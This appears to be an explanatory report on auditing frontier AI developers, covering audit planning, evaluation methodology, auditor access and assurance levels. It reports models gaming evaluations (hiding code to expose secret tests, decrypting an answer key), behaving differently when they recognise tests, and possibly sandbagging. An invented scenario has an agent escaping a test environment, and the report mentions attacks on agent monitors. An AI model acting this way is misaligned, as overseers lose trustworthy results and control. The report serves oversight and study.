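In other industries, auditors typically return to high-risk areas every year, moderate-risk areas every one to two years and low-risk areas every two to three years. Quarterly audits are rare even in dangerous industries, since a single audit can take several weeks. Ad hoc reviews are narrower and quicker, usually taking six to eight weeks.

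Continuous auditing relies on software. For example, a program could compare the people who can copy the model's weights with the approved list every day, and alert the auditors to any difference. That would catch an unauthorised account much sooner than an annual audit. But the program can't judge whether the approved list is too long, so the auditors still have to review it from time to time.

Brundage and colleagues also match the frequency of audits to the speed of change, but they give more weight to events. They suggest examining governance, safety culture and security once or twice a year, reviewing training runs and releases as they happen, and automatically monitoring things that change quickly, such as software settings. For models, reviewing each training run and release seems better than auditing quarterly, because an audit in June reveals little about a model finished in July,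 and the next audit in September may come after the model's release.

### When a conclusion lapses

Readers can't tell from an audit report's date alone whether its conclusions still hold. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the assumptions behind each conclusion, which they call validity conditions, and to downgrade or withdraw the conclusion automatically when an important assumption no longer holds. They propose this for outside audits, but internal auditors could do the same.

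For example, an audit's conclusion that a model's refusals work might apply only to one version of the model, with a particular set of filters, in the company's own app. If the company changes any of these, the refusals may still work, but nobody can cite the audit as evidence that they do until the auditors have checked again.

To make sure changes are noticed, Brundage and colleagues propose that companies warn auditors about planned ones, with automated monitoring to detect others. There are precedents in information security, where certified organisations must keep their controls working continuously, and in aviation, where an organisation must seek an amendment to its approval if it no longer meets the requirements after a change.

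Deciding which changes matter is difficult. Developers may update AI systems far more often than manufacturers change other regulated products, and the effects may be subtle or gradual. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus on how large a change in capability should require a new certificate. If every small update invalidates an audit's conclusions, the company will spend its time renewing audits and may start to ignore the warnings. If only large updates count, fifty small ones could produce a very different system without triggering a review. A sensible compromise would be to set one limit for any single change and another for the combined changes since the last audit.

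### A one-year plan for an invented developer

Suppose a developer called Larkfield has enough internal auditors for 360 working days of auditing a year. The company and all the figures are invented.

The auditors score each of five areas from 1 to 5 for how likely its safeguards are to fail during the year, and from 1 to 5 for how much harm a failure would cause, then multiply the two scores. Areas whose product is 15 or more get an audit every year, and those from 8 to 14 get one every one to two years.

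| Area | Level | Likelihood | Impact | Score | First audit | Days | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of internal agents | System | 4 | 5 | 20 | January to March | 90 | Yearly, plus continuous automated checks |
| Capability tests | Model | 4 | 4 | 16 | April to June | 80 | Yearly, plus a short review of each major model |
| Weight security | System | 3 | 5 | 15 | July to September | 80 | Yearly, plus continuous automated checks |
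| Release decisions | Governance | 3 | 4 | 12 | October to December | 40 | Yearly |
| Incident response | System | 2 | 4 | 8 | Next year | 0 | Every two years |

The four audits take 290 days, which leaves 70 in reserve for surprises.

The scores determine the order of the audits, but their frequency also depends on how quickly each conclusion goes out of date. Larkfield expects to finish several models during the year, so the 80 days for capability tests cover a full audit of 50 days and three later reviews of 10 days each. Under the scoring rule, the audit of release decisions could wait until next year, but the chief audit executive includes it now because it takes few days and the company will make several such decisions.

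Incident response comes last because Larkfield has never had a serious incident, and its managers take this as a sign that their procedures work. The lack of incidents is weak evidence, since nobody has tested the procedures. In the sample plan by Gomez and colleagues, never having tested incident response is a reason to audit it.

Multiplying the scores can also rank a catastrophe below a nuisance. An event with a likelihood of 1 and an impact of 5 scores only 5, while one rated 3 for both gets 9. Raji and colleagues mention the related criticism that governance based only on risk has failed to anticipate the most profound effects of new technology, such as the role of big data and algorithms in the 2008 financial crisis. Larkfield's board therefore adds a rule that any area with an impact of 5 gets an audit every year, however unlikely a failure seems.

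In March, the auditors report that the monitoring of internal agents works as long as agents run only on the company's main computing cluster and none works for more than eight hours without a person's approval. The likelihood score falls from 4 to 2, which lowers the total from 20 to 10.

In April, Larkfield finishes a model that can work on its own for days, and the research team wants to let it. This would break the eight-hour condition, so the March conclusion would no longer apply and the score would return to 20. The chief audit executive uses 25 days from the reserve to examine the monitoring again before the longer runs begin. The audit of capability tests is already due, so the auditors use the new model as their main case. The model is also a more attractive target for thieves, so the score for weight security rises from 15 to 20 and its audit starts in June instead of July.

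In September, an agent gets out of a test environment and reaches another company's server. The monitor raises an alert within minutes, but nobody reads it for eleven hours, and by then routine deletion has removed part of the agent's log. The auditors had checked in the spring that the monitor raised alerts. Checking whether anyone read them was part of the incident response audit, which had been postponed under the plan.

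The likelihood score for incident response goes from 2 to 5, which raises the total from 8 to 20. Once staff have contained the incident, the chief audit executive begins a six-week ad hoc review and uses 40 more days from the reserve, leaving five. She moves the start of the release-decisions audit from October to November and adds a question about whether the executives who approve releases heard about the incident before they approved the next model.

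The board has to hear about these changes. The Institute of Internal Auditors advises the chief audit executive to discuss the process for approving changes with directors and senior managers before drafting the plan. Larkfield's board had agreed that she could spend the reserve without waiting for its next meeting, so the review started the same month as the incident. The next year's plan puts a full audit of incident response first, with quarterly follow-ups until the repairs have held for two quarters in a row.

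## How should evaluations be run so that their results can be trusted?

Auditors need to know what a sound capability test looks like. The team running the test should describe the threat, set a threshold in advance, choose tasks, get the best performance it can out of the model, compare that performance with what people can do, and state the uncertainty before deciding. A mistake at any step can make a dangerous model look safe or a harmless one look dangerous.

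### The threat and the threshold

"The model knows a lot about biology" is too vague to test. "A biology graduate with no laboratory experience could use the model to make a known pathogen" is better, because the team then knows which skills to measure and whom to compare the model with.

When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it started from two threats: AI that makes AI researchers more than ten times as fast, and AI that can acquire money and computers, keep them and evade shutdown. METR could not test either directly, so it measured the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The model's time horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes. METR projected the trend forward to a worst case of about 13 hours by April 2026, and judged that even a 20-hour horizon would be too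 short for either threat.

The judgement about 20 hours is the weakest part of this argument. METR based it on experience with earlier models, which could solve hour-long programming tasks but made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine. Someone could reasonably disagree with the figure, but because METR published it, anyone can compare later models with it.

A company needs to set a threshold before it sees an evaluation's results. Suppose it allows a model to answer at most five of a thousand requests for help with biological weapons, and the model answers ten. With a launch date approaching, someone will point out that six of the ten answers contained only textbook material. That may be true, but the team should have decided beforehand whether textbook material counts. It should also have decided what to do if the result is too uncertain to show whether the model exceeded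 the threshold.

### Faulty tasks and leaked answers

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from open-source projects. The model must fix a fault in the code, and automatic tests check the fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model could not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in at least 59.4 per cent of the 138. In 35.5 per cent, the tests required a detail, such as a function name, that the problem might not have mentioned. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for features that were not in the description.

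OpenAI picked these problems because models often failed them, so the 59.4 per cent figure does not apply to the whole set. But even if every other problem was sound, about 82 of the 500 were faulty. A model that solved all the sound problems and no others would score about 84 per cent. The best score at the time was 80.9 per cent, so the test had little room left to show improvement.

The audit also found errors that raise scores. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce the original fix or details of the problem text for some tasks, which means they had seen this material in training, a problem called contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible.

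OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another test, SWE-Bench Pro. It later withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after finding that about 30 per cent of the test's 731 tasks were broken. Some of the broken tasks accepted incomplete fixes. The ranking service Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

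Models with web access can also look up answers during a test. The Hans India's *Claude AI Learns to Outsmart Its Own Tests, Raising Fresh Ethics Questions* describes how Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which benchmark it was facing, found the encrypted answer key and decrypted it.

Private or newly written tasks reduce contamination, but somebody still has to read a sample of the model's attempts to catch faulty marking. METR did this for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and found seven problematic tasks. Leaving them out raised the model's time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR warned that this correction is biased because it had looked only at failed attempts, where it could find only the mistakes that lowered the model's score.

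### Getting the best out of the model

Elicitation is the effort to bring out the best performance a model is capable of. For AI agents it depends heavily on the harness, the software around the model that gives it tools, keeps track of its work and lets it retry. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) matches the harness to the claim that the evaluator wants to make:

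- To estimate what a model can do, use the strongest credible setup, with the tools and budget a capable user would have.
- To compare models, keep the tasks, marking and budget the same, and use one harness or a fixed set chosen beforehand.
- To test safeguards, attack them as the strongest credible attacker would, within a stated budget.

A standard harness allows a fair comparison between two models, but it can make both look less capable than they are. A limit on tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) can do the same. When the UK AI Security Institute raised the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens in one set of cyberattack exercises, performance improved by up to 59 per cent and was still rising at the highest limit. OpenAI therefore wants evaluators to describe such a score as a lower-bound estimate.

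A low success rate can also make a model seem safer than it is if an attacker can keep trying. Suppose a model succeeds at a cyberattack in only 5 per cent of attempts, and each attempt costs $20. An attacker who can recognise success would pay about $400 on average for each successful attack.

In its playbook, OpenAI asks outside evaluators to run its models at least once in Codex, its programming agent. This is a sensible minimum, but METR's preliminary comparison suggested that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max did worse on METR's tasks in Codex than in METR's own harness, with a time horizon of under an hour in Codex. The playbook also comes from the company whose models are being tested, and it leaves open how to evaluate misalignment.

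Good elicitation takes time. NPR reported that SecureBio had four business days to test OpenAI's Astra model before release and reduced the scope of its work. According to a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, 20 business days or more are often needed.

### Human baselines and uncertainty

A score of 60 per cent is hard to interpret without knowing how well people do on the same tasks. METR times human contractors as they complete most of its tasks, so it can express a model's ability in working hours. But an hour of test work may be easier than an hour of real work. In 2025, METR gave an AI agent a small set of real software tasks. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the agent's code often passed every automatic test but very rarely passed human review.

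METR gave a 95 per cent confidence interval of 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Much of that width reflects chance in the selection of tasks, and using different tasks can change the estimate considerably. When METR (2026) updated its tasks in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent, while those for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent.

An interval of this kind doesn't cover the evaluator's decisions, such as how to count cheating. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run on the same harness. In some tasks, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests. In another, it extracted source code containing the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

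| How METR counted cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

Counting cheating as failure may underestimate the model's ability, since it might have solved some of the tasks without cheating. Counting it as success gives the model credit for work it did not do. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust.

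Counting cheating as success used to change the estimates much less. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the estimate was 3 hours 48 minutes if cheating counted and about 2 hours 45 minutes if it did not. For GPT-5.4, the figures were roughly 13 and 6 hours. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the higher figure was more than 20 times the lower one.

METR had judged 20 hours too little for either threat, but only the lowest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol is below that. METR still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend and other test scores that OpenAI had shared. That conclusion may well be right, but it depends partly on OpenAI's own measurements.

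### What the evaluator has to ask the developer

Only the developer knows some of the facts that make a score believable. When METR tested GPT-5 in August 2025, it sent OpenAI an "assurance checklist" of questions. METR reported that the answers made it more confident that its results were not misleading. It used a checklist again for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and published a summary.

| What METR needed to assume | What OpenAI stated |
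|---|---|
| Training had not made the results misleading | It had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities, and no direct training pressure had pushed the model to hide misaligned reasoning |
| The model was not suddenly much better at deceiving evaluators | The abilities METR measured fitted the trend in training compute, and OpenAI had no particular reason to think the reasoning was harder to monitor than METR would assume |
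| OpenAI had no better evidence of its own | It knew of nothing that directly contradicted the core results, and had shared any technique or tool known to improve performance drastically |
| The model had no unexpectedly easy way to sabotage evidence or security | OpenAI did not rely on it for critical safety or evaluation work, or let it do security-critical work without some human oversight |

OpenAI also gave METR confidential information about the assumptions behind the 20-hour figure. METR did not independently verify any of these statements. A false answer about training could undermine the whole evaluation, and an outsider with access only to the model would have trouble detecting it. An internal auditor could check the same answers against training records and ask the engineers for their best-performing setup.

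### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It often appears in the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that evaluation awareness in Chinese models had risen from almost none to nearly the level of American models within a few months. Some tests are easier to recognise than others, and *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) provides a tool for measuring how easily models can recognise each one.

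If a model recognises that it is being tested and then behaves differently, the evaluator has a problem. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models behaved in a safety test at OpenAI and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the test. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that the test measured whether models respect warnings, and that the real cases came from anonymised Codex records. Success rates were 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points lower in the test. Depending on the model, the reasoning mentioned a test in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of test cases, compared with 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of real ones.

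The models' guesses about the purpose of the test seem to have mattered most. When a model correctly guessed that it should respect warnings, it succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time, compared with 22.8 per cent when it guessed that the test was about resisting malicious instructions, presumably because it then took a genuine warning for a trick. Hsu and Arnesen tested this experimentally. Telling the model the right purpose raised its success rate substantially and telling it the wrong one lowered it substantially, while telling it only that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Test cases were only approximately matched to real ones, and six models is a small sample.

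Other models may change their behaviour once they know they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that tempts models to cheat and added one line to its instructions, saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while its predecessor Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. The work covered one task and took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

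The older model's result fits earlier research. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they mention a test. An evaluator therefore cannot assume that awareness always makes a model look better, or that it makes no difference. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment of a model because the model so often mentioned being tested. Declining seems more useful than reporting a score nobody can interpret.

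Counting how often a model mentions that it is being tested also misses cases where it recognises the test but does not write that down. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic has warned its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

A model that recognises a capability test could also deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 for this by giving it reason to think that high scores might block its release or cause the company to remove some of its knowledge. The model still scored 100 per cent on two sets of questions and 99.6 per cent on another task. But in 52 per cent of these samples, its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it recognised an alignment test, compared with none in the control samples. It may have answered well because it realised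 what Apollo was looking for.

A score can occasionally reveal sandbagging. Guessing on a hundred four-option questions should give about 25 right answers, so a score of 10 suggests that the model can identify the right answers and is avoiding them. But *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) found that small models told to underperform tended to favour particular answer positions instead of avoiding the right answers, so this check could miss them.

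METR looks for signs of sandbagging in a model's chain of thought. It found none in 81 transcripts from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, most of which it screened with an automated monitor. That monitor had caught 79 per cent of artificial examples in earlier tests, so METR called its evidence against sandbagging weak.

### What 300 trials without a failure can show

Suppose a team sends a model 300 dangerous requests and it refuses them all. If the model fails on each request with probability p, and the requests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n requests is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean result would have only a 5 per cent chance:

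(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For n = 300, the bound is 1 per cent, or up to 10,000 failures in a million such requests. The true number may be far lower, or even zero, but the team cannot establish that with 300 trials. To lower the bound to one in a million, the team would need about three million trials without a failure.

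A test provides weaker evidence when many of its requests are near-copies of each other. If the team wrote 30 requests and reworded each one ten times, a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the other nine. The test then provides closer to the evidence of 30 independent trials, and the bound is about 10 per cent.

The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use. Suppose all 300 requests were in English, 5 per cent of real requests are in other languages, and the model answers 40 per cent of those. The overall failure rate is then at least 2 per cent, twice the supposed upper bound, and a larger test in English would never reveal it. Attackers make this worse because they look for weak spots. In one test of GPT-5.5, experts at the UK AI Security Institute found a single way around the safeguards that worked on all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had provided.

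Published reward-hacking rates for the same model can differ widely between sets of tasks. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* gives a rate of 4.1 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 in tests by the startup Gray Swan. On another benchmark, peralice found that the same model cheated about 30 per cent of the time.

Evaluation awareness can invalidate the bound even if the content of the requests is perfectly realistic. Suppose the model recognises 80 per cent of the 300 trials as tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other 60 provide evidence of how it behaves when it thinks nobody is testing it, and the bound for that behaviour is 5 per cent. The team can't reliably pick out those 60, because the model may not mention when it has recognised a test. In Hsu and Arnesen's study, the error was in the opposite direction, with the test making the models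 look worse than they were in use.

Developers can make tests more representative by building them from real failures. OpenAI did this after incidents with a model it was using internally, and found that better results on these tests led to safer behaviour in use. OpenAI also uses AI agents to search for failures. Such searches can uncover rare problems that random sampling would miss, but РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026) notes that they do not show how often those problems occur in real use.

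### What an internal auditor should check

Auditors can start by checking whether the test plan, including its thresholds and marking rules, changed after the first results arrived. Some changes are legitimate, for instance when the team discovers that a task is impossible. The team should then report the result under both the old and the new rule, as METR did for GPT-5.6 Sol, and someone outside the team should approve the change.

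A model can look safe by chance if some test runs go unreported. A model that fails 1 per cent of the time has about a 5 per cent chance of getting through 300 requests without a failure. If the team runs ten such tests with fresh requests, the chance that at least one shows no failures rises to about 40 per cent, and reporting that one alone would be badly misleading. Auditors can find missing runs by comparing the report with the computing logs. If the team fixed the safeguards between runs, it can fairly treat the earlier results as belonging to a different system. It still has to retest with new requests, because the fix may work only on those the model failed on before.

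To check for weak elicitation, auditors can ask the product engineers how they set up the model for their hardest work, and whether the testers used a setup as good. They should also check whether performance was still rising when the budget ran out, and count refusals, since a refusal doesn't prove the model is unable to do the task. If the score is close to a threshold, an outside specialist could spend a week trying to beat it.

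Auditors must also check that the team tested the version the company intends to release. On 11 November 2025, OpenAI told METR which version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was final. The next day it said that a bug might have affected that version and that METR should ideally repeat its tests. METR sent OpenAI a draft report two days later. An internal auditor can compare a digital fingerprint of the tested model's weights with that of the release version, and do the same for the filters, instructions and tools. If anything differs, the team should repeat every test that the change could affect before an executive approves the release.

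## How much access do auditors need, and how much confidence does it give?

An internal auditor can compare the tested model with the released one because both are on the company's computers. An outside auditor can do so only if the company allows it. How much access an auditor needs depends on the claim being checked. The kinds of access below run roughly from shallowest to deepest, and each is listed with a claim that nobody can properly check without it.

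| Access | Claim that depends on it |
|---|---|
| Public product | Customers get the same filters that the company tested |
| Early access to the model | The unreleased model is safe to release |
| Version without safeguards | The model knows too little biology to help with a weapon, even if its refusals fail |
| Chain of thought | A low score means the model lacks the ability and did not hold back on purpose |
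| Weights and activations | A thief could not remove the refusals with a little extra training |
| Training data | The company removed instructions for making pathogens before training |
| Internal documents and incident logs | The last time a dangerous answer got through, the company found the cause and fixed it |
| Staff interviews | Staff follow the release procedure even when a deadline is close |

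The public product shows what customers get, but it is a poor guide to what the model can do. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that filters can hide a model's full abilities, and usage limits may stop an evaluator from running enough trials. Once the product is public, it is also too late to delay the release.

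A version of a model without safeguards, often called a helpful-only model, answers even harmful requests, so auditors can see capabilities that refusals and filters would otherwise hide.

An auditor who has the weights can fine-tune the model, or train it a little further. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) report in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that researchers have almost entirely undone models' safety measures by fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples. An auditor who can only send the model questions may therefore underestimate what someone who stole the weights could do with it.

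Interviews and incident records show what people do, which may differ from what the procedures require. Gomez and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX, where audits found that staff systematically failed to follow documented procedures.

Some of the most useful access is fairly safe to grant. Gomez and colleagues rate the security risk as low for organisation charts and board minutes, medium to high for interviews and incident records, and highest for weights and technical logs. An auditor checking whether executives followed the release procedure needs the minutes and interviews, but not the weights.

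Documents can sometimes replace access to the model. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, whose weights anyone can download, it tried to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make the model by fine-tuning it. Few outsiders have the infrastructure to run such experiments. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that the company instead spent several weeks sharing its methods and results with outside assessors, whose feedback led it to change the fine-tuning process. The assessors could judge whether the experiments were well designed, but they had to trust that OpenAI had reported the results correctly.

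### Is it enough to question the model?

In Casper and colleagues' terms, an auditor with black-box access can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word. White-box access covers everything inside the model, including its weights and its activations (the numbers it computes while working on an input). Outside-the-box access covers material around the model, such as code, training data, documents and the company's own test results.

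"Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" argues that auditors need more than the ability to send a model inputs and see its outputs. A model can receive so many different inputs that auditors have to guess which ones matter. They could easily miss a backdoor, a hidden trigger that switches on harmful behaviour, and no finite number of good answers can rule one out. With only black-box access, auditors also can't study the parts of a system separately, so when a dangerous request fails, they may not know whether the model refused or a filter blocked the answer. And a company that knows the test questions can train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying problem.

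White-box access lets auditors search for faults more efficiently. They can calculate how small changes to an input would affect the output, and use this to find inputs that make the model fail. These inputs often look like gibberish that a human tester would be unlikely to type.

An auditor can also look for information inside the model. Suppose she wants to know whether a model flatters users by adapting its answers to their politics. With black-box access, she can only compare the answers it gives to conservatives and liberals, but with white-box access she can also train a simple program to guess a user's politics from the model's activations. If the program fails, the model probably isn't using that information. That failure is stronger evidence than even-handed answers, although a better program might succeed. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are imperfect and that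 nobody has yet scaled up a thorough analysis to large models.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues for black-box access as the minimum for any informative audit, because it provides direct evidence of how the system behaves, works whatever the model's internal design, and carries less risk than deeper access. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' argument, since a minimum can fall short of what a rigorous audit needs. The practical disagreement is over which claims justify deeper access. White-box access seems most valuable for claims about rare failures, hidden abilities and stolen models, and least valuable for claims about how the company makes decisions.

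In January 2024, Casper and colleagues found that outside audits of leading proprietary models had, as far as the public knew, relied on black-box access and a few documents. Some outside evaluators have since gained more access. By November 2025, OpenAI was giving evaluators early versions of its models and selected internal test results. Those testing for biological and cybersecurity risks could use versions with and without safeguards, and several organisations could read the chain of thought.

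But in January 2026, Charnock and colleagues still found that access was inconsistent and that evaluators often couldn't verify what companies told them and typically got days rather than weeks. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues suggest that black-box access may be enough for a minor update, grey-box access for a large jump in ability, and white-box access for an even larger change or when the release depends on the evaluator's result.

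Evaluators have since gained access to companies' internal systems. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had carried out a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI. Both exercises revealed new vulnerabilities. Judging by these public accounts, outsiders have gained more access to reasoning, documents and monitoring systems than to weights and activations.

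### The four AI Assurance Levels

How far a reader should trust an audit depends on more than the auditor's access. For example, an auditor could have every document but only a week to read them. Brundage and colleagues therefore define their proposed AI Assurance Levels by the auditor's access, the audit's scope and length, and what the auditor still takes on trust.

AAL-1, or limited assurance, covers one AI system and usually takes a few weeks to a few months. Auditors test several versions of the model, read its chain of thought and switch its filters on and off. They also receive an organisation chart, written statements from the company and limited internal information. They take most of the company's statements at face value, so they can find glaring faults but can't rule out deliberate concealment. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing had produced no evidence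 that the system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks.

An AAL-2 audit, which gives moderate assurance, takes months and covers the company's practices as well as one or more systems. Auditors get grey-box access, records of decisions and computing use, samples of training logs, reports of past incidents, and interviews with staff in several departments. They rerun some of the company's evaluations and check that the model they tested is the one customers are using. Such an audit can expose careless work, favourable results picked from a larger set, and gaps between policy and practice. But the auditors assume that their samples are representative and that the company isn't actively deceiving them, so the company could still hide a training run or keep up a long deception.

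An AAL-3, or high assurance, audit lasts for years. Auditors have white-box access to all models, may examine any system or decision, and monitor changes continuously. They review major training runs and releases as they happen. They also track how the company uses its computing power, known as compute accounting, to look for undisclosed training runs. They should detect most concealment, but this assumes that the monitoring works and that at least one auditor is honest and competent. A sophisticated deception could succeed if someone compromised the monitoring or the hardware, or if several parties conspired.

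At AAL-4, or very high assurance, auditing is continuous, and auditors assume that the company may be trying hard to cheat. Several independently chosen teams inspect sites without warning, check the hardware for tampering and keep logs that nobody can alter unnoticed. Rewards encourage employees to report hidden computing. These measures should reveal deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs. A company could still evade them through an entirely new way to cheat or an unknown flaw in well-studied encryption. Brundage and colleagues compare this level to the verification of arms control treaties, and think it might one day support an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China.

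They recommend AAL-1 as the baseline for all frontier AI because auditors can already do it and it gives better evidence than a company's assessment of itself. They estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, because a missed fault at such a company could do more harm and an AAL-1 audit reveals little about the company beyond the system it covers. An AAL-2 audit would cost perhaps $1 million or more. In January 2026, they expected AAL-2 to become feasible by the middle of the year if companies and auditors invested in protecting secrets and standardising methods.

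The levels are preliminary, and real audits may not fit neatly into them. In length, Apollo Research's four months at OpenAI would match AAL-2 and Transluce's six-week pilot would match AAL-1. But AAL-2 also requires evaluators to check the company's statements, so being embedded for four months is not enough by itself.

### Why the higher levels are not ready

An AAL-3 auditor must be confident that the company has not left out anything important. This is difficult because a small action can have large consequences. Someone could switch off a safety feature, or carry the weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. Compute accounting could limit the size of any hidden training run, but it is technically hard to do well.

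The evidence that would convince an outsider is often what the company most needs to keep secret. One possible solution is a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving a statement about private data without revealing the data. A company might one day prove that it trained a model in a certain way without showing anyone the model. The method is still too inefficient to use at scale.

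Finally, auditors have to keep checking after the first inspection. Brundage and colleagues suggest embedding auditors in the company, as American regulators do at nuclear plants and large financial institutions. They also suggest devices that send a small, agreed amount of information out of a data centre and let no commands in. They thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, but only if significant investment began soon. Either level could cost several million dollars a year.

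### Can an auditor confirm that the weights are safe from theft?

A company that claims to protect its model weights from theft first has to specify which thieves it means, because a criminal with a stolen password is much easier to stop than a foreign intelligence service. An auditor can't check the claim by testing the model, because its answers don't show who can copy the weights. The security of the public product isn't a reliable guide either, because the company may protect the product well and leave the servers that store the weights exposed.

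Applied to this claim, the four levels would work roughly as follows.

| Level | What the auditor could do | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Read the company's statements about security and look for glaring gaps | Almost anything, since the auditor has not inspected the storage |
| AAL-2 | Interview security staff, read reports of past incidents and test a sample of the controls | An unprotected copy outside the sample, or a theft the company has covered up |
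| AAL-3 | Inspect every system that holds the weights and monitor access continuously | Compromised monitoring, tampered hardware or several insiders working together |
| AAL-4 | Examine the hardware, inspect sites unannounced and reward staff who report a theft | A method of attack that nobody has thought of |

Copying model weights leaves the originals in place, so a company may not know that its weights were stolen. At AAL-2, the strongest conclusion auditors can honestly draw might be that the sampled controls worked between two dates and that they found no sign of theft. An insurer might accept that, but a government worried about a foreign intelligence service probably should not, because the service would look for weaknesses in the controls the auditors didn't sample.

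### The case against deep access

Every auditor with access to secrets is another person who could lose, leak or misuse them. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a malicious evaluator who uses a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack. Even grey-box access can reveal trade secrets. Researchers have worked out details of a model's size and design from its output probabilities. An evaluator who works for several developers might also pass on know-how unintentionally.

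Attackers also target evaluators. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key it used to access public models and had later systematically probed its publicly accessible infrastructure. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information, but an evaluator that held a frontier model's weights would be a far more attractive target.

Deep access also takes staff time. Someone has to set up secure accounts, answer questions and supervise visitors, and the people who know how to do this may be too busy.

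Casper and colleagues reply that auditors can use most white-box methods while the weights stay on the company's servers. They add that employees may be more likely than auditors to pass know-how to competitors, because AI companies regularly recruit each other's researchers. But they are unsure whether companies could, without help from the law, give auditors as strong a reason to follow the rules as employees have.

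Charnock and colleagues recommend reducing the burden on staff by using standard terms, which would save negotiating time, and by having one person coordinate each evaluation. They also argue that the benefits of more access may outweigh the drawbacks, since companies often invite outside evaluators voluntarily. That argument is weak because companies have mostly volunteered for shallow access, which doesn't show that deeper access would be worthwhile.

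The risk of theft is a good reason not to give auditors a copy of the model's weights, but a much weaker reason to stop them from reading incident reports in a locked room at the company's offices. A company that refuses both on security grounds should have to justify each refusal separately.

### How companies and auditors can protect secrets

The simplest protection is to show each auditor only what their work requires. Gomez and colleagues describe a tiered system in which general auditors read policies and board papers through ordinary company systems, and only technical specialists see the model weights, attack logs and detailed evidence from security incidents.

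The specialists work in a clean room, a computing environment with no connection to outside networks. It prevents them from copying text, attaching drives or taking screenshots, and logs what they do. For the most sensitive material, such as the encryption keys that protect the weights, they must visit a secure room at the company's headquarters. On-site inspection is common in other fields. Casper and colleagues mention the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear facilities.

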